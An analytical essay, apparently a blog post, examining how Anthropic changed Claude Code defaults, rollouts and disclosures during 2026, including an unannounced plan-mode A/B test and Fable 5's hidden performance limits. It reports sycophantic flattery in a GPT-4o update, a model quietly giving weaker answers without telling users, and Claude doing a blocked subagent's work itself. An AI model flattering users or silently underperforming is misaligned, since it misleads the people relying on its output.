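Anthropic responded to the complaints about length by releasing a Concise output style on 20 August. It is safer than the April length limit in one respect, because users choose it and can turn it off if their code gets worse. No published results show whether it affects coding quality.

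Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Its launch page compared it with Opus 5 on nine benchmarks, and it scored higher on all of them, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66.4% against 52.3%). Maier points out that Anthropic produced both sets of scores and didn't state the effort level for Opus 5. Benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench score completed tasks, so even a fair comparison wouldn't show whether the new model asks before it changes a user's plan.

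## Changing defaults and releasing in stages

Anthropic's evals had shown a slight loss of intelligence before it lowered the default effort in March 2026. The company judged the gain in speed worth it, but users disagreed. A larger eval would have measured the loss more precisely, but not how long developers will wait for a better answer.

A small average loss can also be a large loss for some users. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude does equally well at high and medium effort on 90% of tasks because they are easy. On the other 10%, it succeeds 60% of the time at high effort and 40% at medium. Switching from high to medium lowers the average success rate by only two percentage points, but a developer who uses Claude only for the hard tasks loses a third of their successes.

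The remedy was also broader than the problem, since only some users had very long waits. The interface also looked frozen during long pauses, which was part of the problem. According to Anthropic's changelog, in April the company began showing hints sooner during long operations, and then added messages such as "almost done thinking". These messages make a pause easier to bear without reducing how much the model thinks, although they don't shorten the wait or save tokens.

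### Two dates for the reversal

The postmortem dates the whole reversal to 7 April, but the changelog entry for that day doesn't list individual subscribers. An entry on 22 April, the day before the postmortem, records the increase in the default for Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

If the changelog is right, the lower default lasted up to 49 days for individual subscribers, instead of 34. They would also have had no break from the problems between 10 and 16 April, after Anthropic fixed the caching bug and before it introduced the length limit. Anthropic may have raised their default earlier through a server-side flag and recorded it only when the code changed, but it did not say so in the postmortem.

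### Why most users stayed on medium

Anthropic disclosed the lower default in the product dialog and included instructions for changing it in the 4 March changelog. The next day, Claude Code began displaying the effort level beside its logo and progress indicator, and on 14 March it gained an `/effort` command. However, on 10 March Anthropic made the effort level less visible by replacing a persistent icon with a brief notification.

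Most users kept the medium setting anyway. This is weak evidence that they preferred it, because many people never look at a setting and others assume the company has chosen well. Anthropic encourages that assumption in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), which advises using the default for most tasks and says it matches what most people would want to spend.

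A default that is too low is also harder to notice than one that is too high. At high effort, users can watch the progress indicator and see their usage limit shrink. At medium effort, they would have to notice a file that Claude didn't open or a test it didn't run. Hallie recommends a higher effort level when Claude skips a file, fails to run the tests or gives up partway through a large change, and a more capable model when it clearly tried and still failed. But users can tell which problem they have only if they know about the setting and check how Claude worked; otherwise they just see a worse answer.

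Users told Anthropic that they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. An advantage of this default is that the people who need to change it will notice, because someone who finds Claude slow will look for a way to speed it up.

### The defaults in November 2026

Most users who leave everything unchanged are now on medium effort again, with a different model. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists Opus 5.5 as the default model on every subscription plan, on the API and on most cloud platforms. These are the defaults for effort, compared with those that apply when a developer uses the API directly:

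| Model | Default in Claude Code | Default on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Medium |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | High |
| Opus 4.7 | Xhigh | High |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and 5.1 | High | High |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | High | High |

Anthropic calibrates effort levels separately for each model, so medium on Opus 5.5 isn't the same amount of work as medium on Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or exceeded Opus 5 at high on coding and office work. Opus 5.5 also tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. In March, by contrast, users kept the same model, and it did less work.

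The comparison with Opus 5 shows whether an upgrade made things worse, but not how much better Opus 5.5 would be at high effort, which users need to know to choose a level. Anthropic reports that at higher levels, Opus 5.5 tested more edge cases and checked more of its work, but also made more choices on its own. Given the complaints that Opus 5 assumed too much, more effort may not suit everyone.

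Anthropic has chosen its defaults in different ways. According to Hallie, Opus 4.8 at its default gave better results than Opus 4.7 at its default for about the same number of tokens. But for coding with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's guide for API developers recommends starting at xhigh, one level above the default. Its guide for Sonnet 5.5 recommends medium for well-specified coding tasks and high for harder or longer ones, which may explain why that model has different defaults in Claude Code and on the API.

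Older versions of Claude Code saved a single effort level for all models in the user's settings file. Opus 5.5 ignores that saved level and starts at medium until the user chooses again. The separate calibration is a good reason for this, but a developer who chose high after the quality problems in spring may be back on medium without having chosen it.

### What the promised stages involve

For any change that could trade off against intelligence, Anthropic promised soak periods, a broader eval suite and gradual rollouts. It gave no durations, group sizes or thresholds, and didn't say who decides whether a change goes ahead. A team could arrange the stages like this:

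| Stage | Who runs the change | What the team measures | Who decides | What stops the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader evals | Test machines only | Success, time and tokens for each model | The author and the owner of the affected code | A drop larger than a limit set beforehand |
| Soak period | A small group, for one or two weeks | Complaints, interruptions, cache misses | Someone other than the author | A reproducible fault or an unexplained rise |
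| Gradual rollout | 1% of users, then 5%, 25% and everyone | The same figures, compared with users who don't have the change | A product lead approves each step, and the engineer on call can stop it | A threshold set before the first step |

A soak period gives slow faults time to appear. The caching bug appeared only when someone resumed a session after an hour's pause, so an afternoon of testing could easily have missed it. The group that gets a change first should include customers, because an internal experiment made the bug hard for employees to reproduce.

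Claude Code is updated so often that a soak period overlaps with several releases. For example, five versions came out between 29 June and 3 July. If the change under test has its own feature flag, the team can keep that change the same for the whole group while the rest of the program is updated.

In a gradual rollout, the team should choose at random which users get the change and keep each user in the same group throughout. The users without the change then provide a comparison for the same days. This would have helped on 26 March, when Anthropic shipped the caching bug and announced tighter session limits at peak hours. The limits applied to users with and without the new version, so a difference between the groups would have pointed to the bug.

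The decision to reverse a change is easy when it simply breaks something, but the lower default effort would have produced mixed results, with shorter waits and more complaints. The team therefore has to decide in advance how much quality it will give up for shorter waits. It might agree to keep medium effort only if the typical wait falls by at least 30% and the share of sessions in which users correct Claude rises by no more than one percentage point. Without such a rule, people who have worked on a change for weeks can always find a number that supports keeping it.

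Users began to complain soon after the March rollout, so a trial with 5% of users would probably have drawn the same complaints from far fewer people. Anthropic still wouldn't have learned the right rule from a staged release.

### Looking in the right sessions

A rollout can include many users and still miss a fault that affects only some of their sessions. Suppose that users complain in 5% of all sessions. A new fault affects only sessions that someone resumes after a long break, which make up 5% of the total, and doubles the complaint rate there to 10%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to

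0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 10% = 5.25%.

With the same significance level and power as in the prompt tests, the number of sessions needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.0525 × 0.9475) / 0.0025² ≈ 122,000.

If the team compares only resumed sessions, the difference is five points instead of a quarter of a point:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

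Each group needs about 8,600 sessions to include 430 resumed ones. If each group runs 10,000 sessions a day, the team could detect the fault in less than a day by looking only at resumed sessions, but would need 12 days if it looked at all sessions. A one-week rollout that tracked only the overall rate would probably miss the fault.

The team has to think of checking resumed sessions before it knows about the fault. It could routinely check 20 kinds of session, such as very long ones, those with many tool calls and those on each operating system. Keeping false alarms rare would then require a stricter threshold, which raises the number of resumed sessions needed from 430 to about 820, still less than two days of data. In practice the numbers would be somewhat higher, because several sessions from the same annoyed user aren't independent evidence.

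A technical measure can be much more sensitive than complaints. The caching bug caused repeated cache misses, which should be rare in a healthy session, so a few dozen resumed sessions might have been enough to reveal the problem. Anthropic writes that it manages cache use carefully, but the bug may not have stood out because it affected too few sessions to noticeably change the average cache-miss rate over all requests.

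### Who judges which changes qualify

The promise covers any change that could trade off against intelligence, so someone first has to recognize that a change might do so. A lower effort setting clearly qualifies. The caching change was a less obvious case, since it was supposed to remove old reasoning only once.

The changelog contains many similar cases. On 27 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to send a notice instead of the file's content when the model reread an unchanged file, which saved tokens. On 3 November it removed the notice, so rereading the file returns its content again. Anthropic gave no reason in the entry. The model may have needed the content repeated, or the saving may have been too small to matter.

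Two other changes from that November could affect quality. A subagent, a helper that Claude starts for part of a task, no longer inherits the session's effort level if it runs on a different model. It uses the level saved for its own model, or that model's default, so a developer who raises the session to xhigh may get subagents that work at medium. Claude Code also began showing the model only the beginning and end of long commands in certain notifications, to save context. Both changes may well be harmless, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic considered them risky enough for a soak period.

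A July change to another default suggests that the definition may be too narrow. Claude Code has a tool that lets the model stop and ask the user a question. From version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, if the user didn't answer within 60 seconds, the tool returned an instruction to continue without an answer. Alders's blog post *Claude Code* (2026) reconstructs what happened, with most of the research done by Claude. A user filed a complaint about six hours after the release, and it eventually drew 384 approving reactions and 143 comments. Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, about 44 hours after introducing it.

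This default mainly gave up some of the user's control for speed, so it might not have counted as a trade-off against intelligence. It could still do serious harm to the work, since a wrong guess about what the user wants can waste an hour of otherwise competent coding. Alders doubts that people approved every step of the release, but the public record doesn't show whether they did, or whether the change had a soak period. If it had one, the group was too small or too unlike the customers to raise the objections that customers did.

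Anthropic undid this default in two days, while the medium effort default lasted for weeks. One likely reason is that Claude Code printed a message when it continued without an answer, so users could see what had happened, quote the message and agree that they didn't want this behavior. Claude Code printed no such message when medium effort led Claude to read one file fewer.

A mechanical rule would leave less to judgment. The team could run the old and new versions on the same recorded sessions and compare what each version sends to the model. If the instructions, the conversation or the effort level differ, the change would go through the stages unless someone documents a reason to skip them. This would have caught all three spring changes if the recordings included an hour's pause. The rule would also slow down many harmless changes, which a team that releases almost every day might find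 hard to accept.

### The promises of September 2025

Anthropic had promised better detection once before. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, it traced several weeks of complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models:

- A routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a longer context window.
- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
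- A compiler bug sometimes made the system overlook the most probable next token.

The routing error shows how a fault can go unnoticed while it is small. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

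Anthropic was already releasing infrastructure changes to small groups first, a practice known as canary deployment. That didn't reveal these bugs, partly because the evals were too noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company promised more sensitive evals, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating user feedback without compromising privacy.

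Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's evals detected it. The company may still have kept its earlier promises, because checks on the model-serving layer can't detect most faults in the harness. Such a check typically sends a fixed question to the production servers, with its own instructions and effort level, and grades the answer. If the servers work properly, the answer is as good as ever, even if the harness is faulty.

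The servers worked properly in spring 2026. The fault was in the content of Claude Code's requests, although every request was valid.

A continuous check on the harness has to start with a task typed into the public build at its default settings. It should use the same feature flags as customers' copies, and some of the test sessions should include an idle hour. Each of these runs takes much longer than a single question, so the team can do fewer of them and will detect only larger declines in quality.

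The September work may still have helped. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that the API and the model-serving systems were unaffected. In 2025, bugs in that layer had overlapped for weeks and confused the investigation. With that layer ruled out early, the engineers at least knew to look in the harness.

### When the numbers favor a bad change

In April 2025, a staged test encouraged OpenAI to release a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained the decision on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

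The update had done well on OpenAI's evals, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy eval that could have confirmed this. It released the update based on the positive test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI each had a warning before the release, from evals at Anthropic and from people at OpenAI, and each judged that other benefits outweighed it. The OpenAI case is more troubling for gradual rollouts because users tend to reward flattery, at least for a while, so a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident.

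Claude Code could produce similarly misleading numbers. According to Hallie, at lower effort Claude tends to ask the user for more context instead of using tokens to find things out, and it checks in sooner. Users would then send more messages and get each reply faster, which could look like greater engagement on a dashboard. A team that measured only speed and activity might conclude that its customers were happier.

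It is more useful to measure results, such as whether users later undo Claude's edits or ask for the same fix twice. This data takes days to collect, which is another reason for a soak period longer than a few hours.

OpenAI said it would block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good, and would treat behavior problems as reasons to stop a launch, as it does with other safety risks. It also said it would introduce an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a release. Anthropic's April promise includes no comparable rule for when testers and metrics disagree.

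### The release path in October 2026

Claude Code already used gradual releases before the April postmortem. A week earlier, its changelog described a Windows tool as "progressively rolling out". Anthropic promised to also release changes gradually when they might make Claude's work worse.

By October, a typical change passed through several stages after it joined the main code, as Wang describes:

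1. The change sits behind a feature flag, and Anthropic's employees use it first.
2. It goes out on the latest channel, whose users get new versions first.
3. It reaches the stable channel, which follows behind.
4. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, repair the fault with a new change, or withdraw the broken version.

The person who wrote a change knows best what might go wrong, and the engineer on call can act at any hour. Relying on them works well for crashes and obvious errors, but someone else needs to judge trade-offs, because the change's author has usually already decided they are worth making.

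The delay between the channels protects users of the stable channel only if somebody notices a fault before it reaches them. With a one-week delay, Anthropic could have kept both the length limit, which lasted four days, and the 60-second timer, which lasted two, from reaching stable users. The caching bug lasted 15 days, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause once it was looking, so stable users would still have received that bug a week later. A delay would have helped even less with the lower default effort, which Anthropic believed was an improvement.

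Feature flags allow a faster reversal, but they don't reach everyone. Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't fetch flags in sessions that run through third-party cloud providers. Since 6 November, any user can also switch the fetching off. In both cases, Claude Code uses the values built into the installed version, so Anthropic can't use flags to give a change to 1% of these users first. If a built-in value is wrong, they keep it until they install a version that corrects it.

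## Telling users about changes and experiments

Anthropic can use a feature flag to change how Claude Code behaves overnight. Users don't have to install anything and may not find anything written about the change, so it's hard for them to connect a week of poor results to something Anthropic did. In April the company promised to explain its product decisions better, but it didn't promise to announce every change. Most disputes in the following months were about changes that users discovered for themselves or found deep in a long document.

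### The dialog, the new channels and the reset

The postmortem mentions a notice to users for only one of the three spring changes, the lower default effort. Boris Cherny, writing as bcherny, said a dialog in the product notified users of the change and let them opt out. He also said the team has a principle of not changing settings on users' behalf. The new default only partly fits that principle, because it preserved explicit choices but changed the effort level for everyone who had never chosen one.

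In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Pro plan customers couldn't change the default effort in Cowork or in Claude's desktop version. These customers could learn from a notice why the answers had changed, but they couldn't do anything about it.

After reading Cherny's account of the caching bug, a Hacker News user made a more practical suggestion. The user hadn't known that a break in a conversation could raise its cost or lower its quality, and thought users should make that choice themselves. The user suggested that Claude Code show a message when a conversation resumes, with the percentage of the five-hour limit that the full conversation would use and how much less it would use without old thinking. The message would also have helped to find the bug, because someone who had agreed to drop old thinking once, and then saw Claude forget things on every later turn, could have reported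 that specific problem.

Anthropic instead promised two general channels, the @ClaudeDevs account on X and central threads on GitHub, neither of which reaches developers who use only the terminal. Posts on X spread quickly but are hard to find a month later. GitHub threads stay near where users already report bugs.

One well-documented use of the account came on 11 June 2026, when Anthropic changed a safeguard in its new model, Fable 5. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post. In it, Anthropic announced the change, explained its original decision, apologized for it and told API developers what their programs would receive. This is close to what Anthropic had promised in April. But Anthropic was responding to an outcry, two days after the original decision took effect, and it also gave a statement to Wired.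 Anthropic could keep its April promise this way without ever giving users advance notice.

The company also reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April. A reset gives back what a subscriber has used in the current period, so someone who has used 80% of a limit regains that 80%, while someone whose period has just started regains almost nothing. The compensation therefore depended on timing and not on how much of a subscriber's limit the caching bug had used up, and Anthropic had fixed that bug 13 days before. People who had already canceled got nothing. The postmortem doesn't mention refunds for customers who pay by the token, for whom a cache miss costs money.

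### What the changelog covers and omits

The changelog is the most detailed official record of changes to Claude Code. Anthropic generates the public page from a file on GitHub. The page lists about 40 additions and changes for 6 November 2026 alone, not counting bug fixes. It covers new settings, permission rules and defaults, as well as cloud sessions, Claude Tag and Code Review, which run at least partly on servers. So Anthropic can list server-side changes there if it chooses to.

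A few entries describe Claude Code's instructions to the model. According to one from 6 November, when a safeguard stops a subagent, Claude Code now instructs Claude to try again with a narrower prompt or inform the user, instead of doing the subagent's work itself. According to another from 9 November, Claude's design guidance now treats Inter and Space Grotesk as good default typefaces. These entries summarize the instructions without quoting them, and they don't include test results.

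The wording of an entry can matter a great deal. "Reduced verbosity" would have made the April length limit sound harmless. An experienced user who read the actual text, which set a limit of 25 words between tool calls, would have known what to look for and how to counter it in their own CLAUDE.md.

One entry of 4 November describes a change that resembles the caching change of March, though the loss is much narrower. Anthropic removed an earlier fix that had kept the model's thinking when a user resumed a conversation started on version 2.1.286 or older, and it warns in the entry that this thinking "can now be dropped". A user who notices the loss can find the explanation, but it is far down a list of dozens of items about gateways, runners and sign-in cards.

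Anthropic (2026) also publishes a short weekly digest. The digest for 25 to 29 May reports that Opus 4.8 had become the default model for several plans, with high effort by default. Most users missed this kind of information in March. However, a digest has room for only the largest changes.

For the rest, users rely on outsiders who examine each release. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.183* (2026) lists changes in a version from 18 June, including an instruction in the core system prompt to always write tests when completing coding tasks. A developer whose one-line fixes started coming with new test files could find the likely reason there. Such lists and the log that Piebald keeps can show changes to text that ships inside the program, but not which users have a flag turned on or what Anthropic's servers do with a request.

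Anthropic properly explained the year's largest prompt change, an 80% cut. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar discussed it at a public event that Willison hosted in July, and Shihipar followed with a long post. But size is a poor guide to which changes need explaining, since the length limit was an instruction of only two sentences.

Besides prompt text, users have asked about model choice. InfoQ reports that people on Reddit found Claude Code handing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the verbose logs showed it. One of them pointed out that someone working interactively notices and corrects weak work, while an automated pipeline may carry the error through three more tasks before anyone sees it. For customers who run such pipelines, a line in the output naming the model would be more useful than an announcement.

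### Should every prompt change come with a notice?

A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ thought it deceptive to publish benchmark results with one system prompt and then give users another: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed." The argument has merit because Claude's score in Claude Code depends on both the model and the harness, and after the prompt changes, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the score still holds.

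A dated record would also let users test their suspicions. Someone who notices shorter, less careful work on 17 April could look up what changed on the 16th, add a line to CLAUDE.md that overrides it, and compare the results. They could then name a suspected cause when they report the problem to Anthropic.

The number of changes weakens the case for announcing each one. Claude Code has a separate prompt for each recent model, and new versions appear almost daily. If a notice goes out every day, every bad result will come soon after one, and users will blame the change whether or not it was responsible. This could easily produce more of the mistaken complaints that made the real ones hard to recognize in March. A searchable log avoids most of this problem because people consult it only when something goes wrong. Anthropic can then reserve prominent notices for changes to defaults and anything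 it considers risky enough for a soak period.

Competition is a weak reason to withhold the prompt's wording, since competitors can already read it in Piebald's log and would gain little from knowing how long Claude's replies should be. It is a better reason to withhold eval results or the workings of a safeguard. Osmani asks for transparency about when Fable 5 sends a request to another model, but accepts that Anthropic can't publish how it detects distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers), because attackers could use the description.

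Keeping a log of old and new prompt wording for each model would probably take Anthropic little work, because its tools for reviewing prompt changes presumably already show what changed.

### The plan-mode test of March 2026

In plan mode, Claude Code writes out its approach before it edits anything, and the user approves the plan or sends it back. In March 2026, a developer building a tool to display these plans noticed that they had become terse. When asked about this, Claude replied that its instructions capped plans at 40 lines, forbade context sections and required it to delete prose before deleting file paths. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, so the developer inspected the program's code. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that the code contained an A/B test named `tengu_pewter_ledger` with four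 variants, "null", "trim", "cut" and "cap".

The engineer responsible replied on Hacker News that the plan-mode prompt had hardly changed since the Claude 3 models, and that newer models needed less direction. The engineer hypothesized that with shorter plans, users would hit their limits less often and still get similar results. The developer and a few thousand others had received the strictest variant. The engineer had ended the test because early results showed little effect on limits.

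A comment in *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the code, explains the design. In the two weeks to 2 March, the median plan was 4,906 characters and one in ten exceeded 11,617. Users rejected about 20% of plans under 2,000 characters and 50% of those over 20,000. The test's main measure was the average cost of a session, because Opus output costs five times as much as input.

According to the comment, the cap could backfire if Claude writes a plan, counts its lines and edits it down, which would use more tokens than a long plan. To detect harm, the team watched for negative feedback, tool errors and a rise in requests per session, since a plan with too little detail leads to more corrections later.

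These precautions are sensible, but they measure only part of what a plan is for. The engineer wrote that planning keeps the model on track and gives the user confidence in what it is about to do. None of the listed measures records whether a user understood the plan. The rejection figures don't show this either, because long plans tend to be for difficult tasks, and users would reject plans for those tasks more often at any length. A short plan also gives the user less to object to.

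Anthropic's employees used a different planning mode, and the test left them out as a reference group, so their ordinary use could not have revealed that a 40-line plan was annoying.

On Hacker News, many commenters objected more to Anthropic not telling users about the experiment than to the experiment itself. One wanted to know about such tests and be able to choose a different behavior, which would also show Anthropic what users prefer. Another argued that a company can no longer study whether Claude Code helps its staff, because any poor result might come from being in the wrong test group. Defenders answered that large software companies run thousands of experiments at once and that a language model gives different answers every time anyway.

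The second defense doesn't work well. Random variation averages out over many sessions, but the effect of a cap on every plan a user makes persists. If two of a company's ten developers were in the strictest group, the company would see a difference between colleagues that more data from the same people wouldn't remove.

No published result shows that the test lowered the quality of anyone's code. Users also had a separate, well-founded complaint that they weren't told about it. The engineer answered quickly and candidly, but only because a customer had inspected the program's code. Anthropic's terms forbid users to decompile its software except where the law overrides that ban, and the developer later removed the technical details from the post.

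### High effort as the number 10

The August 2026 dispute was about the effort setting. A user saw "high" effort appear as the number 10 in some Fable 5 sessions on version 2.1.236 or later, and inferred that Anthropic had quietly turned high effort into something like low.

Claude Code's source from the spring let employees enter effort as a number, and converted anything up to 50 to low, up to 85 to medium and up to 100 to high. The 10 looked alarming because it is very low on that scale, but the same number could mean a different level of effort on another scale. Shihipar reportedly replied that only the mapping from names to numbers had changed and that evals showed no loss of performance.

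Both accounts fit what the user saw, because the displayed number would be the same either way. If Anthropic had introduced a new scale and Fable 5 treated 10 on it like the old value, the model would do as much work as before. If the model still followed the old scale, it would do much less.

A test of token use could have, because a real drop from high to low should be far easier to see there than in a pass rate. Suppose token use varies between runs with a standard deviation as large as its average, and that the change cuts the average in half. With the significance level and power used for the prompt tests, the number of runs needed in each group is

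*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.5)² ≈ 63.

Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 250 runs per group. An outsider with access to both kinds of session could do this, although a comparison with an older version of Claude Code would also include the effects of every other difference between the versions. An outsider can't check the eval result. How informative Shihipar's statement is depends on the number and type of tasks behind it, and Anthropic had also found no regression before it released the length limit.

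claudenews (2026), in *Anthropic Quietly Moving the Goalposts Again*, reacted to a post about the test by the X user argofowl. The comment accepts that Anthropic might want to test its effort scale, but complains that there was no obvious note in the changelog and that developers could waste hours looking for a fault in their own code. A named setting, it argues, should mean roughly the same thing from one day to the next.

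That expectation is reasonable within one model, although users already have to relearn the levels when they switch models. If the mapping changed while the model stayed the same, a short note such as "the numbers have changed, but the amount of work has not" would have been easy to write and would have given users a claim to test. The evidence suggests that Anthropic left users to discover the change and guess at its meaning, four months after it had created an account for explaining such changes. It doesn't show that quality fell in August.

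### Announcing a test without spoiling it

Experimenters have a good reason not to tell people which version they have. Suppose users complain in 5% of sessions with the old prompt and 6% with the new one. If Anthropic tells only the users with the new prompt, some of them will look for faults, and their complaint rate might rise to 8%, which would make the new prompt look three times as harmful as it is.

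Suppose Anthropic tells everyone that a test of plan mode is running but not who is in which group. Suspicion may raise both complaint rates by two percentage points, to 7% and 8%. The difference is still one point, but because complaints are more common, Anthropic would need about 10,900 sessions per group to detect it, compared with 8,100 before. Collecting a third more data is a modest burden for a company of Anthropic's size. After the test, it could publish the variants, the result and a way for users to see which version they had.

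This works less well if the difference is obvious, because anyone who receives a 40-line plan after months of long ones will guess which group they are in. But the main measure in March was cost, and users' expectations affect cost less than they affect complaints.

Anthropic can also let users opt out and still run a fair test, provided they do so before it assigns the groups. The two groups remain comparable, though the result applies only to users who were willing to take part.

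Since 6 November, Claude Code users have been able to switch off feature flags, which works as a partial opt-out from experiments. Doing so would have kept a user out of the plan-mode test, because the built-in value there was the ordinary prompt, but it doesn't affect tests that run entirely on Anthropic's servers. It also changes how Claude Code behaves outside experiments. With flags off in auto mode, for example, it asks about or denies any action that the server can't check, unless the user changes another setting.

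### The hidden limits on Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately made a model, Fable 5, less effective at certain tasks and chose not to show users when this happened. It released the model on 9 June with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's original passage about this, which the blogger Jonathon Ready had pointed out. The passage concerned requests aimed at frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems or designing the chips used to train them.

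Fable 5 visibly handed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, but it would keep answering requests about frontier development, only less well. According to the passage, Anthropic could limit these answers by modifying the prompt, adding a steering vector (a pattern that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

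A small share of all traffic can be a large share of some customers' traffic. If those organizations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. The real figure was probably lower, because companies that build language models are likely to be heavy users.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company has limits because it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

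Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. According to Fortune (2026), they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. A developer who gets poor code from a model that usually writes good code may build on it, or spend days searching for the mistake. Someone flagged by accident would be even worse off, because they would have no reason to suspect it and no decision to appeal. The secrecy also makes the error rate hard to know, since users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

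Within two days, Anthropic reversed its decision to use hidden safeguards. It explained in a @ClaudeDevs post that users can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so they must be robust, which takes time. Hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, and had allowed a faster launch. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff", the phrase it had used in April about the lower default effort.

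| | Version of 9 June | Version announced on 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Fable 5, with reduced effectiveness | Opus 4.8 |
| What the user sees there | Nothing | A notice naming the model |
| What an API developer receives | An ordinary-looking answer | A refusal with a reason, or a marked answer from another model if the developer has chosen that |

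The system card's changelog records the replacement, and the current text omits most of the original description. The original wording can still be found in Willison's post and in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, among other places. Willison welcomed the new visibility but would have preferred that Anthropic drop this category of restriction.

Visible safeguards had the drawback of flagging some harmless questions. Anthropic writes that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner. Osmani gives the example of the biology safeguard sending a question about someone's favorite lobe-finned fish to Opus. But users can recognize a mistake like that and complain about it.

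The same is true of people who test models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The testers could see when this happened, so they knew which results to distrust. If the limit had been hidden, they would have recorded low scores on those tasks as Fable 5's real ability.

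By early November, Claude Code had added a setting that let users choose whether to switch models when a safeguard flags a message, including an "Ask each time" option.

### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic made this statement in the April postmortem, less than seven weeks before it released Fable 5 with hidden limits.

The sentence, read literally, is incompatible with the limits. It makes no exception for particular subjects or customers, and deliberately making a model less effective is intentional degradation in any ordinary sense. Hiding the limits made this worse, because a user who got a bad answer about training software could no longer take the April assurance as a reason to look for an accidental cause. They might have used `/feedback` to report a regression that Anthropic had introduced deliberately.

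In context, the sentence addresses users' narrower suspicion that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude for everyone to save computing power. The Fable 5 limits targeted a use that the terms prohibited, and Anthropic described them in a public document on the day of release. All safeguards make a model less useful for something, and hardly anyone calls it degradation when Claude refuses to help with a weapon. On this reading, the June limits were a badly designed safeguard and have no bearing on what happened to Claude Code in the spring.

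Anthropic probably meant the narrower reading, and nothing about the June limits suggests that it had weakened models to save money. But readers of the postmortem couldn't have known that the sentence excluded safeguards, and unlike the June limits, a refusal is visible to the person asking. The @ClaudeDevs post gives a more useful standard: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Users can hold Anthropic to that whenever a request goes to another model, although they still can't prove from outside that no hidden limit exists.
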